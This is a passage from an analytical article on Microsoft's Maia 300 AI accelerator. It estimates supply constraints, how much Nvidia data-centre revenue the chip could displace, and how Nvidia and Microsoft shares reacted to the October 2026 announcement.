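| HBM4 stacks | 2.4 million | 8 million | Direct, at the memory makers |
| Data-centre power | 0.6 GW | 2.1 GW | Inside Microsoft's own sites |

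TSMC makes chiplets on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. If each of Maia 300's four computing chiplets measured 200 square millimetres, about 300 would fit on a wafer. If 70 per cent of them worked, one wafer would supply enough for 52 processors. Small chiplets are less likely to contain a defect. At the same defect density, only 24 per cent of chips four times as large would be flawless (0.7 to the fourth power), although designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

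A leading TSMC process typically turns out tens of thousands of wafers a month once it is running at scale, so an order of 19,000 in a year is large but not impossible. However, the two-nanometre process is new, and Apple and AMD want it too. Nvidia is less of a rival for two-nanometre wafers in 2027, because TSMC makes Rubin on a three-nanometre process. But Microsoft does compete with Nvidia for three-nanometre wafers, which it needs for Maia 300's other chiplets.

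Advanced packaging may be a tighter limit. Before Microsoft can use the chiplets, TSMC has to mount them beside the memory stacks on an interposer, a base with much finer wiring than a circuit board. TSMC calls this process CoWoS. Perhaps 15 interposers that hold eight memory stacks each fit on a wafer. If so, Maia 300 needs more than three times as many packaging wafers as two-nanometre wafers. Nvidia is the largest CoWoS customer and needs it for every Rubin. 台灣產經新聞網 expects Microsoft's order to increase competition for this capacity.

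Only three companies make HBM in volume: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Maia 300 and Rubin each carry eight stacks of HBM4 with the same total capacity, so if HBM4 ran short, every Maia 300 would use up the memory for one Rubin. Microsoft may have a small advantage because its chip doesn't need such fast memory. Maia 300's bandwidth works out at 2.25 TB/s per stack, against 2.75 TB/s for Rubin. Slower memory is generally easier to make, so Microsoft might be able to use some stacks that Nvidia would reject.

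Even if every chip is delivered, Microsoft needs data centres with enough power to run them. A large site can wait years for a grid connection, much longer than it takes to make a chip. Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft could end up with chips in stock that it had no powered building for. In July 2025, he had told investors that the company had added more than two gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the previous year. A million Maia 300s would use about as much power as that year's expansion provided, and the expansion also had to serve Nvidia's chips and ordinary cloud computing. Microsoft has been building faster since then, but Maia 300 will still have to share new sites with the Rubin racks it is buying.

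Of the four limits, Microsoft controls power most directly, since it decides which racks go into its buildings. It has to bid for packaging and memory against Nvidia, which orders far more and can commit to suppliers earlier. Microsoft also has less reason than most rivals to compete with Nvidia for the last unit of capacity, because it can buy the GPUs Nvidia makes with that capacity.

### What happened with Maia 200

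Microsoft missed its schedule for the previous chip, Maia 200. In June 2025 The Information reported that mass production of the chip, then code-named Braga, had slipped from 2025 to 2026, a delay of at least six months. The reported causes were design changes requested by OpenAI, unstable simulations and staff turnover. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported that the chip was on its way to data centres in Iowa, with the Phoenix area next, when Microsoft announced it on 26 January 2026.

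If Microsoft planned to receive its Maia 300 chips evenly over 2027, a six-month delay would halve that year's total, from 300,000 to 150,000 or from a million to 500,000.

Changed requirements and unstable simulations are less likely to cause trouble again, because they arise during design and Microsoft has already announced Maia 300's detailed specifications. It also unveiled the chip in the autumn, as The Information had said it would. The greater risk is now in manufacturing, because Maia 300 combines a new TSMC process and a new generation of memory with a more complicated package.

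The slow build-up of Maia 200 is arguably a worse sign than its late start. If Microsoft had made 50,000 by August, that would be about 7,000 a month since January, and fewer if production began earlier. Delivering 300,000 Maia 300s over a full year would take 25,000 a month, and a million would take about 83,000. Microsoft may have kept Maia 200 volumes low partly by choice, since it had little reason to order many of a chip it was about to replace. Still, it has never produced an accelerator at close to the rate it now needs.

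Microsoft also has to keep releasing new chips quickly after Maia 300. It announced Maia 200 more than two years after Maia 100. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said in January that the company's next challenge was to match the yearly releases of Nvidia and Google. Putting Maia 300 into production in the first half of 2027 would come fairly close to a yearly schedule. Starting in December 2027 would leave almost two years between Maia 200 and Maia 300.

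### How to tell in 2027 whether the plan is on course

The earliest test is whether Microsoft brings Maia 200 to GitHub Copilot and Foundry by the end of 2026, as it has promised. If those services still aren't using the chip in spring 2027, the software is probably taking longer than expected, and a large supply of Maia 300s would not fix that.

Microsoft's suppliers may offer clues about chip volumes before Microsoft does. 台灣產經新聞網 names Marvell, a US chip company, as Microsoft's design partner, and expects signs of new orders at the Taiwanese packaging and testing companies ASE and King Yuan Electronics between late 2026 and early 2027. Such companies rarely identify their customers, so a rise in their orders would be weak evidence by itself. If Marvell moved forecast custom-chip revenue from 2027 into 2028, that would be a clearer sign of a delay.

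By the middle of the year, Microsoft should be able to name data centres where Maia 300 is serving customers, as it named Iowa for Maia 200. The number of completed clusters would be a better measure of deployment. Each cluster has 12,288 accelerators and draws about 21 megawatts of rack power. At that size, 300,000 chips would make 24 full clusters and a million would make 81. If Microsoft had only one or two showcase clusters at the end of 2027, the plan would have slipped badly.

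Half a gigawatt of Maia 300 racks running by December would match the 300,000-chip order, and about 1.7 gigawatts would match the million. If Microsoft instead reports gigawatts "contracted" or "planned" for Maia, the figure could be much higher than the power used by chips in service. An offer to rent Maia 300 to outside customers would be a good sign for supply, since Microsoft's own services come first.

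## Estimating how much Nvidia revenue could be displaced

Racks holding 300,000 Maia 300 chips would draw about 0.5 gigawatts, and racks holding a million would draw about 1.7. The price of the Nvidia hardware that could have run on the same power is a rough ceiling on Nvidia's lost revenue. The actual loss depends on what Microsoft would have bought if Maia didn't exist.

Only part of Maia's work will displace Nvidia's chips, because people use more inference when it is cheaper. Suppose Microsoft's users need 100 units of inference at today's cost, and the company adds Maia chips that can do 40. If lower costs let it offer longer answers and more agents, and usage rises to 125 units, then 25 of Maia's 40 units are new work and only 15 come at Nvidia's expense. Maia could also reduce Nvidia's revenue without taking any work from its chips, since a customer with an alternative can ask for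 a lower price on everything it still buys.

### Why a shortage of power makes displacement more direct

The example assumes that Microsoft has room for both kinds of chip. A new building might instead have 100 megawatts for accelerators and more demand than any accelerator could satisfy. Without Maia, Microsoft would fill the building with Nvidia racks. If it gives 40 megawatts to Maia, Nvidia sells only enough racks to use the other 60. When power is short, Maia displaces Nvidia's chips whether it runs an old feature or a new one, because Microsoft would otherwise have used that power for Nvidia's chips.

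Nvidia makes much the same point when it sells its own systems, calling power "the ultimate constraint" and performance per watt the defining measure of AI infrastructure.

A power shortage also limits how much Nvidia can lose. If Microsoft's claim of 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt held against Rubin, half a gigawatt of Maia would do the work of 0.7 gigawatts of Rubin racks. Microsoft might have bought all 0.7 gigawatts from Nvidia if it had enough power, but with only half a gigawatt available, it could have bought at most half a gigawatt of racks.

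The megawatt-for-megawatt rule fails in older, air-cooled data centers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks need liquid cooling, so the alternative to Maia 300 there would be a cheaper Nvidia server or no accelerator at all. The rule also fails if Nvidia's chips are harder to get than electricity, because Maia would then use power that would otherwise go unused.

### Nvidia's sales and its customers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that and other data-centre customers for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

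Neither number isolates Microsoft's spending on inference. The hyperscale total combines several companies, and Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia doesn't report training and inference separately. Microsoft also rents GPU capacity from smaller cloud companies such as Nebius, so some of its demand probably reaches Nvidia through the other group.

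Sales to that other group rose by 195 per cent over the year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70 per cent. The hyperscalers' share of data-centre revenue therefore fell from roughly 68 to 56 per cent. In-house chips may have contributed, but the fall is weak evidence of that, because AI start-ups, governments and specialist clouds have all been buying heavily from a smaller base. The hyperscalers' share has also risen slightly since the previous quarter, when Tunguz put it at 55 per cent.

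The ceiling needs an annual figure to stand against. In Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, data-centre revenue for the second quarter is $89.0 billion, up 18 per cent from the first, which puts the first quarter at about $75 billion. For the fourth, Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion. If data centres keep their 93 per cent share, they will bring in about $121 billion of that:

75 + 89 + 108 + 121 = about $393 billion for the 2027 financial year

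That year ends in January 2027, before Maia 300 can have much effect. The next financial year is the better comparison because it covers nearly the same months as calendar 2027. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's managers expect revenue to grow by roughly 75 per cent in that next year. If data-centre sales grow at that rate, they will reach about $690 billion.

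### The ceiling for half a gigawatt and for 1.7 gigawatts

Nvidia's managers also said that its revenue per gigawatt had risen from $18 billion with Hopper to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the August 2026 earnings call. Hopper was the generation on sale when Microsoft announced Maia 100 in 2023. Each megawatt that Microsoft gives to Maia in 2027 will therefore displace more than twice as much Nvidia revenue as it would have in 2023.

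The $40 billion figure looks high. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, estimates that a Vera Rubin data centre costs $47 billion per gigawatt (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). If that covers the whole site, only $7 billion is left for the building, the power equipment and everything from other suppliers, which seems too little. A high figure is still appropriate here because the estimate is meant to be a ceiling.

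| | 0.5 GW of Maia (about 300,000 chips) | 1.7 GW of Maia (about a million chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sales at $40 billion per gigawatt | $20 billion | $68 billion |
| Share of data-centre revenue, 2027 financial year (about $393 billion) | 5% | 17% |
| Share of data-centre revenue, 2028 financial year (about $690 billion) | 3% | 10% |

These amounts count only the power that reaches the racks. If Nvidia's gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, Maia's matching figures are 0.6 and 2.1 gigawatts, and the ceilings rise to $24 billion and $84 billion, or about 3 and 12 per cent of the later year's revenue. Nvidia also says careful power management can fit up to 30 per cent more GPUs into a large site. If the figure of $40 billion per gigawatt doesn't account for this, the ceilings should be higher still.

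Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). In the lower case, half a gigawatt of Maia could displace at most that much Nvidia revenue.

Nvidia would also lose the revenue only once for each batch of Maia chips. A million Maia 300s delivered over two years would displace up to $34 billion of Nvidia hardware a year, about 5 per cent of the revenue expected for Nvidia's 2028 financial year. The loss would recur only if Microsoft kept adding Maia capacity at that pace or replaced old GPUs with Maia chips.

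Microsoft's budget makes it doubtful that Nvidia could lose close to $68 billion in a single year. Microsoft expects capital spending of more than $175 billion in calendar 2026, according to Ehsan. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said in January that roughly two-thirds of the latest quarter's spending had gone on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. At that proportion, Microsoft would spend about $117 billion on such equipment over the whole year. Filling 1.7 gigawatts with Vera Rubin would take almost 60 per cent of that, and Microsoft would also need equipment for training and for Azure customers. The 2027 budget may well be larger, but without Maia, Microsoft would probably have built less than 1.7 gigawatts of inference capacity.

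### Why Nvidia's total revenue might not fall in 2027

Nvidia probably doesn't currently lose a sale each time Microsoft buys one fewer rack, although the calculation so far assumes it does. In August, Nvidia's managers said their growth forecast was limited by supply, with memory, power, land and production capacity all short. If Nvidia is selling everything it can make, it can offer the racks Microsoft doesn't buy to other customers. Even Amazon, which has its own chips, plans to add two million Nvidia GPUs over three years.

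The timing of Nvidia's forecasts fits this. In August the company expected growth of about 70 per cent for the 2028 financial year. Microsoft announced its Maia plan in October, and in November Nvidia raised its forecast to about 75 per cent. Five percentage points on $393 billion is almost $20 billion, about as much as the ceiling for half a gigawatt of Maia. Nvidia may have raised the forecast because it had secured more components since August. Managers also tend to sound confident, and Nvidia's had a particular reason to reassure investors, because this was the first results call since Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, resigned as chief executive. Still, they would probably not have raised the forecast if they expected Microsoft's plan to leave them with unsold racks.

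The queue protects Nvidia only while other customers have the money and electricity to take more hardware. Maia could also reduce how much Nvidia can supply, by using memory and packaging capacity that both companies need. That seems a smaller risk for 2027, because Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

A rack that Microsoft turns down becomes a lost sale for Nvidia only once supply catches up with demand. Microsoft might therefore move a good deal of work to Maia in 2027 with little visible effect on Nvidia's revenue, while the same shift in 2028 or 2029 could noticeably reduce it.

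### Why Evercore ISI's estimate looks lower

Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, estimates that Maia will make up about 10 per cent of Microsoft's spending on AI chips by early 2027, according to Ehsan. Ehsan infers from this that Nvidia's near-term exposure is small. The estimate is hard to compare with the ceiling because it is based on what Microsoft pays for Maia, while the ceiling is based on what Nvidia would have charged for its own hardware.

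The gap between those two prices can be large. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so hardware it sells for $40 billion costs it roughly $10 billion to make. Microsoft's own racks won't be quite that cheap, because it orders fewer parts than Nvidia and spreads its development costs over fewer chips, but it avoids most of that margin.

Suppose that $1 of Maia chips uses as much power as $3 of Nvidia chips, and that Microsoft spends $10 of every $100 on Maia and the other $90 on Nvidia's chips. Without Maia, Microsoft would have had to spend another $30 with Nvidia to use the same power, bringing the total to $120. Nvidia would then have lost a quarter of its potential sales to Microsoft, even though Maia accounted for a tenth of the spending. The loss would be 18 per cent if the ratio were two to one, and 31 per cent if it were four to one.

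The two methods give fairly similar dollar estimates. If Microsoft were spending $100 billion a year on AI chips, which is only a round guess, Evercore's estimate would put Maia at $10 billion. If each dollar of Maia displaced two to four dollars of Nvidia's products, Nvidia would lose $20 billion to $40 billion in sales, which is at or above the ceiling for half a gigawatt.

This again assumes that Microsoft is short of power. If its budget is the tighter limit, Microsoft could not have spent the extra $30 in the example, and each dollar spent on Maia displaces only one dollar of Nvidia revenue. With the same guess about total spending, the displaced revenue would be $10 billion.

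The dates differ too. Most of the planned Maia 300 deliveries come after early 2027, so a share of 10 per cent then could be much higher by December. An analyst who expected 300,000 chips for the year would also have arrived at a much lower share than one who expected a million.

### What is likely to stay with Nvidia

Training is the safest part of Nvidia's business with Microsoft because the Maia plan doesn't cover it. The value of that training business is unknown, but it won't necessarily shrink as Microsoft uses more Maia chips. If Microsoft saves money on inference, it can use some of it to train larger models.

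Much of Azure's rental business should stay with Nvidia as well. A company that rents accelerators has usually already chosen its hardware, often because its programs run on Nvidia's chips. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that Anthropic had committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing capacity based on Nvidia's systems. Microsoft could not move that work to Maia without Anthropic's agreement.

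Customers ask for Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the company's platform for programming its GPUs. An AI model relies on many small programs called kernels, each of which carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication. Nvidia and outside developers have spent years writing and tuning kernels in CUDA. These don't run on Maia, so somebody has to write equivalents, check that they give the same answers and make them fast. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* lists CUDA and Nvidia's networking equipment among the foundations of demand for its products. Kerravala goes further, arguing that Nvidia's protection against rivals has always been the systems, software and supply chain around the chip rather than the chip itself.

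That protection is weaker for the work Microsoft wants to move. Most developers write models in PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them, so they can move a model to another chip with little new code if the kernels for that chip exist. The Maia 200 software kit that Guthrie described in January supports PyTorch and includes a compiler for Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run on more than one kind of chip, as well as a lower-level language for programmers who want closer control. A team of engineers can spend months on kernels for a model that answers billions of requests and still save money, but the same effort would make no sense for a small company with twenty different models on rented GPUs.

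When an analyst asked about custom chips on NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang argued that Nvidia's hardware handles every stage of AI, runs every leading model and is available in every cloud. That breadth is a good reason for a cloud company to stock GPUs for customers whose needs it can't predict. It matters less for Copilot, because Microsoft chooses the models itself.

Microsoft is also still buying Nvidia's newest systems. It planned to be among the first clouds to offer Vera Rubin, and Blackwood lists Azure among the five clouds running the racks by November. According to Kerravala, hyperscalers brought the racks into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. That speed gives Nvidia an advantage in the competition for power. A rack installed in late 2026 will probably use space and power for years, and Maia 300 won't enter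 production until 2027. Unless Microsoft removes working GPUs, Maia can compete only for new sites and space freed by older equipment.

However, Microsoft plans to use Maia widely. It already runs OpenAI's models on the chip, and McCallion says GitHub Copilot and Foundry are next. Copilot should add a lot of volume because coding agents call models so often.

Foundry could reduce the share of Azure that runs on Nvidia hardware. A developer who pays for tokens there, rather than renting a GPU, mostly cares about price, speed and answer quality, and has no CUDA code that would break if Microsoft changed the hardware. As more outside customers buy AI this way, CUDA protects less of the demand for Nvidia's chips. A sensible guess for 2027 is that Maia will take a large share of the growth in Microsoft's own inference, some of the growth in Foundry's, and almost none of Microsoft's training or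 GPU rental.

### Whether Microsoft can use Maia to get a better price

Discounts would reduce Nvidia's gross profit more than losing the same amount of revenue to displaced sales. If Nvidia lost $20 billion in sales, it would also avoid about $5 billion in production costs, so its gross profit would fall by about $15 billion. Discounts totaling $20 billion on the same hardware would reduce gross profit by the full $20 billion because production costs wouldn't change.

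Even small discounts could cost Nvidia billions of dollars a year if several customers won them. Hyperscalers bought about $60 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, or $240 billion at an annual rate. A 5 per cent discount for all of them would cost Nvidia $12 billion a year in gross profit, nearly as much as losing half a gigawatt to Maia. If only Microsoft won the discount, and it bought $60 billion of Nvidia hardware a year (again only a guess), the loss would be $3 billion.

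There is no clear sign of such discounts yet. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the current quarter, before recovering slightly in the 2028 financial year. But HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* attributes the fall largely to more expensive memory and other components, and to supply constraints. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the 2028 financial year. That presumably means higher prices, which would be surprising if big customers were winning discounts.

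Microsoft has little leverage while Nvidia has a queue of buyers, because Nvidia can sell the same racks to someone else. Maia might still help Microsoft get earlier deliveries or better payment terms, but outsiders probably couldn't see those in Nvidia's accounts. Microsoft's leverage should grow when supply improves, if Maia is working well by then. It will also be greater for inference hardware than for training systems, because Microsoft has no Maia chip for training.

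### What Nvidia's growth since Maia 100 can and cannot show

Nvidia's revenue was about $18.1 billion in the last quarter before Microsoft announced Maia 100 in November 2023. Its quarterly revenue is now more than six times that. Nvidia grew this much while its biggest customers were building their own chips, so an investor could reasonably conclude that in-house chips are nothing to worry about.

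Nvidia's sales have grown even as hyperscalers have designed their own chips, so a hyperscaler's decision to design a chip is not enough by itself to reduce them. But that growth doesn't show how much Nvidia would have sold without those chips. Quarterly revenue might still have been $115.8 billion, because Nvidia could not have made more hardware, or it might have been $10 billion higher.

Microsoft's part in that record is an especially poor guide to a year in which it installs several hundred thousand of its own chips, because it barely used them during those three years. Even 90,000 Maia 200s, the top of the range for what it had made by August 2026, would have displaced less than $5 billion of Nvidia's hardware at Vera Rubin prices.

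Displacement would also be hard to see in Nvidia's total revenue, even if it were large. Spread evenly over a year, the $68 billion ceiling for 1.7 gigawatts comes to $17 billion a quarter. Nvidia's revenue grew by $19.6 billion between its second and third quarters, so one quarter of similar growth could hide the entire quarterly loss. A better measure would be how much Microsoft spends with Nvidia for each new gigawatt of AI capacity, but neither company publishes that figure. If it fell while Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt continued to rise, Maia would be the most likely explanation.

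## Reading the share-price reaction and the analysts' responses

On 12 October 2026, Microsoft's shares closed 1.14 per cent higher at $541.15 and Nvidia's closed 1.29 per cent lower at $226.32. Ehsan, who reported both prices on the investor site 24/7 Wall St., put Microsoft's market value at $4.02 trillion and Nvidia's at $5.46 trillion. Microsoft therefore gained about $45 billion, and Nvidia lost about $71 billion. Ehsan thought investors treated the Maia plan as a small transfer of value from Nvidia to Microsoft.

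A $71 billion loss in market value is ordinary for a company of Nvidia's size, although it is large compared with the Nvidia sales that half a gigawatt of Maia could displace, which are at most about $20 billion. On 12 August, Nvidia's shares added roughly $170 billion in market value within an hour of the opening, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Gains 3.2%, Adding Around $170 Billion in Market Value* (2026).

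### Separating Maia from the day's other news

Economists test whether news moved a share with an event study. They estimate what the share would have done without the news, using the movement of a benchmark such as a market index, and subtract that from what it did:

unexplained move = actual move − (usual sensitivity × benchmark's move)

The table is based on a sensitivity of one, meaning that a share usually moves 1 per cent when the benchmark moves 1 per cent. A share with a sensitivity of two usually moves 2 per cent. The index figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026).

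| Benchmark | Benchmark's move on 12 October | Nvidia's unexplained move | Microsoft's unexplained move |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −0.06% | −1.23% | +1.20% |
| Nasdaq Composite (many technology companies) | −0.44% | −0.85% | +1.58% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | about −2.6% | about +1.3% | not comparable |

Nvidia's shares did badly that day compared with the whole market, but fairly well compared with other chip companies. The chip index is the better benchmark because it reflects news that affects the whole industry, and there was important news of that kind. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, had warned at a conference in Singapore that a lack of capital could hold back AI construction more than shortages of chips, memory or electricity. Intel's chief executive shared the concern. *Broadcom, Intel chiefs warn capital crunch is AI's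 real risk* (Holloway, 2026) covered the warnings at about the time US trading opened. The chip index had also fallen in each of the three previous sessions, so the slide began before Microsoft announced anything.

Changing the assumed sensitivity doesn't make the Maia explanation convincing. Nvidia fell half as much as the chip index, so its fall would look unusually large only if it normally moved less than half as much as the index.

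The chip sell-off looks much more like worry about funding than a reaction to Maia. If Maia had caused it, the companies that sell GPUs should have fallen furthest and the memory makers should have held up, since a Maia 300 carries as much HBM as a Rubin. But Micron lost nearly 4 per cent and SK Hynix more than 4 per cent. The cause matters because subtracting the sector's move would be a mistake if Maia had driven it.

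Microsoft's gain is harder to attribute to something other than its announcement, because technology was the weakest sector that day. But Meta rose more than 3 per cent, and Salesforce rose more than 2 per cent after a Bank of America upgrade. Investors leaving chip companies may simply have bought other large technology shares. Minute-by-minute prices around Microsoft's announcement would make the cause clearer, provided the announcement reached traders at a different time from Tan's warning.

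### What a one-day move can reveal

Nvidia's share price often moves this much. Rich (2026), in *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Up 1.3%*, reported a rise of that size on 2 October, and Bannon (2026), in *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Jumps 2.1%*, reported a larger one in early trading three days later. Such stories are written because the price has moved, so they overstate the usual swing. Still, if Nvidia's daily moves have a standard deviation of about 2 per cent, which is a reasonable assumption for such a volatile share, the price changes by at least 1.29 per cent on about half of all trading days. Event studies usually look for a move of around two standard deviations, which here would be 4 per cent.

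The expected effect of Maia is also very small relative to Nvidia's value. If investors had learned that morning, with certainty, that Maia would displace a one-time $20 billion of Nvidia's sales, the lost gross profit of about $15 billion would have been 0.3 per cent of Nvidia's market value. With a million chips and $68 billion of lost sales, the loss would have been 0.9 per cent. Normal daily movements in the share price could easily hide a fall of either size.

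Losing $20 billion of sales every year would reduce Nvidia's value by about $250 billion, or 4.5 per cent, if tax took a sixth of the lost profit and investors valued each dollar of yearly profit at $20 (both rough assumptions). If Nvidia's shares had fallen by that much more than the rest of the sector, the drop would have stood out. The closing price therefore gives some reason to think that investors did not start expecting a permanent loss on that scale that day. It doesn't rule out a one-off loss, or a permanent one that they had already allowed for.

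### Earlier news about in-house chips

Investors knew a good deal about Maia 300 by October. *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) was one of several August reports on the launch and production plans. The October announcement added a start date for multi-gigawatt deployments and the promise to make Maia "primary". Some of the October news was better for Nvidia than the August reports, because Microsoft now planned to keep the chips for its own services.

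The August reports don't seem to have caused lasting damage either. Nvidia was down 2.2 per cent at $219.10 on 10 August, the day The Information published its article, according to a price report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *英伟达股价下跌2.05%，报223.830美元/股，总市值报5.39万亿美元* (2026). Two days later the shares reached $224.46, slightly above their level before the article.

The launch of Maia 200 in January had even less effect. Fintool, a financial-data site, reported that Nvidia fell 0.4 per cent and Microsoft rose 1.3 per cent. It also wrongly put Nvidia's past peak above $400, so its figures are approximate at best. Still, it sensibly attributed the muted reaction to the fact that cloud companies had promised custom chips before and Nvidia had kept ahead of them.

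Nvidia's shares reacted more clearly in November 2025, when The Information reported that Meta was in talks to use Google's chips in its own data centres. They fell about 2.6 per cent on a day when the S&P 500 rose almost 1 per cent. AMD fell further, while Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips, rose. That is roughly the pattern to expect when investors worry about in-house chips. On 12 October 2026, by contrast, Broadcom fell nearly 2 per cent, more than Nvidia. The Meta deal would also have threatened Nvidia more directly, because Google would have been competing to supply one of Nvidia's other customers, whereas Microsoft is keeping Maia for itself.

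| Date | News | Nvidia's move | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Meta may use Google's chips | about −2.6% | The wider market rose and AMD fell |
| 26 January 2026 | Maia 200 launch | about −0.4% | Microsoft rose about 1.3% |
| 10 August 2026 | First report of Maia 300 production plans | −2.2% during the day | Nvidia recovered by 12 August |
| 12 October 2026 | Maia 300 announcement | −1.29% | Chip companies fell about 2.6% |

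Investors have reacted far more strongly to other AI news. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in one session in January 2025, after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed that it could build capable models cheaply. Ehsan wrote in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (2026) that the fall reversed once buyers decided cheaper AI would increase demand for chips.

### The following weeks

Nvidia's shares recovered about three-quarters of their 12 October loss the next day. 每日经济新闻 reported the stock down 2.05 per cent at $223.83 on 14 October, which implies a close of about $228.50 on 13 October.

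Technology shares then had their steepest weekly drop since June. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares rebound* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's GPUs, lost a quarter of its value that week as investors worried about data centres built with borrowed money. Nvidia rose when the sector rebounded on 19 October. It closed at $221.97 on 21 October, about 3 per cent below its price before the Maia announcement, and fell another 4.4 per cent the next day, according to Kearing's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Falls 4.4%* (2026). Trouble at Intel set off a wider sell-off late in the month, and chip companies lost $1 trillion of market value in a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap*.

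Nvidia's much larger fall, of 18 per cent over the five sessions to 10 November, had little to do with Maia. Ehsan attributed the fall to a board investigation involving Jensen Huang, a report that Nvidia hardware had reached Chinese companies, and high inflation figures. AMD gained and Broadcom was flat over the same period. A general retreat from GPUs should have hurt AMD as well.

The reaction on 9 November makes a useful contrast with 12 October. Nvidia fell 4.3 per cent that day while the S&P 500 rose 2.3 per cent, and Kearing (2026), in *Nvidia (NVDA) Fell While the Market Rallied*, pointed to the board's investigation, announced the day before. Subtracting the market's move increases Nvidia's fall to 6.6 percentage points, a normal pattern for a reaction to news about a single company.

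Huang resigned on 12 November, and the shares fell by as much as 14 per cent before recovering some of the loss (Revell, *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test*, 2026). Five days later Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled, but the shares fell 2.9 per cent (24/7 Wall St., *Nvidia's revenue doubled to $116 billion and shares still fell 2.9%*, 2026). They closed at $145.98 on 19 November, 35 per cent below their price on the day of the Maia announcement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) linked the decline to the change of leadership and to doubts about whether companies could keep spending so heavily on AI.

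Microsoft's shares stood at $533.16 on 10 November, according to FinancialContent's *Why Nvidia (NVDA) shares are trading lower today* (2026), 1.5 per cent below their close on 12 October. Nvidia's fell 25 per cent over the same four weeks. If investors had been steadily raising their estimate of Maia's value, Microsoft's shares should probably have done better, although other news could have offset the gain.

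### What analysts and investors expect

Most commentators expect Maia to do Nvidia little harm in the near term. Ehsan's October article based this view on Evercore ISI's estimate of Maia's small share of Microsoft's chip spending. In August, MarketBeat's *Microsoft's Maia 300 Chip Targets NVIDIA's AI Dominance*, discussing Microsoft's finances, called Maia 300 "a 2027-and-beyond story" that would not show up in a single quarter's numbers. That timing is hard to dispute, since the chip hasn't entered production use, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect will be once the chip is in use.

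Brokers' ratings suggest the same. In Ehsan's November count, a month after Microsoft announced its plan, 59 of 62 analysts rated Nvidia Buy or Strong Buy. Their average price target was $325.78, when the shares were trading at about $177. Ratings are weak evidence about Maia, both because brokers are often slow to change them and because an analyst can expect Nvidia to lose some inference sales and still think the shares are cheap.

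The reasons brokers gave for cutting their targets are more informative. Baird downgraded Nvidia and lowered its target from $500 to $200, citing uncertainty about Huang's future. Bernstein halved its target when he left, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026). Neither firm gave in-house chips as its reason. Revell reported that analysts still considered Nvidia the "clear leader" in AI chips after the resignation.

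Ehsan saw little immediate danger but argued that the bigger risk, a gradual loss of inference sales, would build over years as inference becomes the larger workload and every major cloud company designs chips for it. An investor could agree and still buy Nvidia shares today if its sales grow fast enough in the meantime. The headline of the German investor article *Kampfansage an Nvidia* (2026), roughly "throwing down the gauntlet to Nvidia", was much more dramatic than the share-price reaction. The article also described Microsoft as a top customer, which is the real reason for concern because the few buyers large enough to justify designing their own chips account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

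These disagreements are mostly about timing and scale. Patrick Moorhead points out that nobody outside Microsoft has tested the chip. His caveat applies to both optimists and pessimists, because a disappointing chip would leave more work for Nvidia.

### Marvell and other suppliers

Some investors look for winners among the companies that help build in-house chips. After the Maia 200 launch, the investment bank BNP Paribas suggested that Marvell and Broadcom could benefit. Marvell has the more obvious connection because it is reportedly Microsoft's design partner for Maia 300. If it earned $2,000 on each chip (an invented figure), 300,000 chips would bring in $600 million and a million chips $2 billion. Nvidia takes in $600 million in about half a day, but that amount would be significant for Marvell, which is much smaller.

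Yet Marvell's shares fell 4 per cent on 16 October, four days after the announcement, along with Broadcom's. An exchange-traded fund holding a range of chip companies fell only 2.7 per cent. Moadel (2026), in *Broadcom Falls 4% as CEO Hock Tan's Capital Warning Hangs Over AI*, attributed the difference to the number of customers. Marvell and Broadcom design chips for a few large cloud companies, so one customer running short of money can delay much of their revenue. Nvidia can sell to many others. Marvell could therefore gain from Maia and still suffer more than Nvidia if Microsoft cut its spending.

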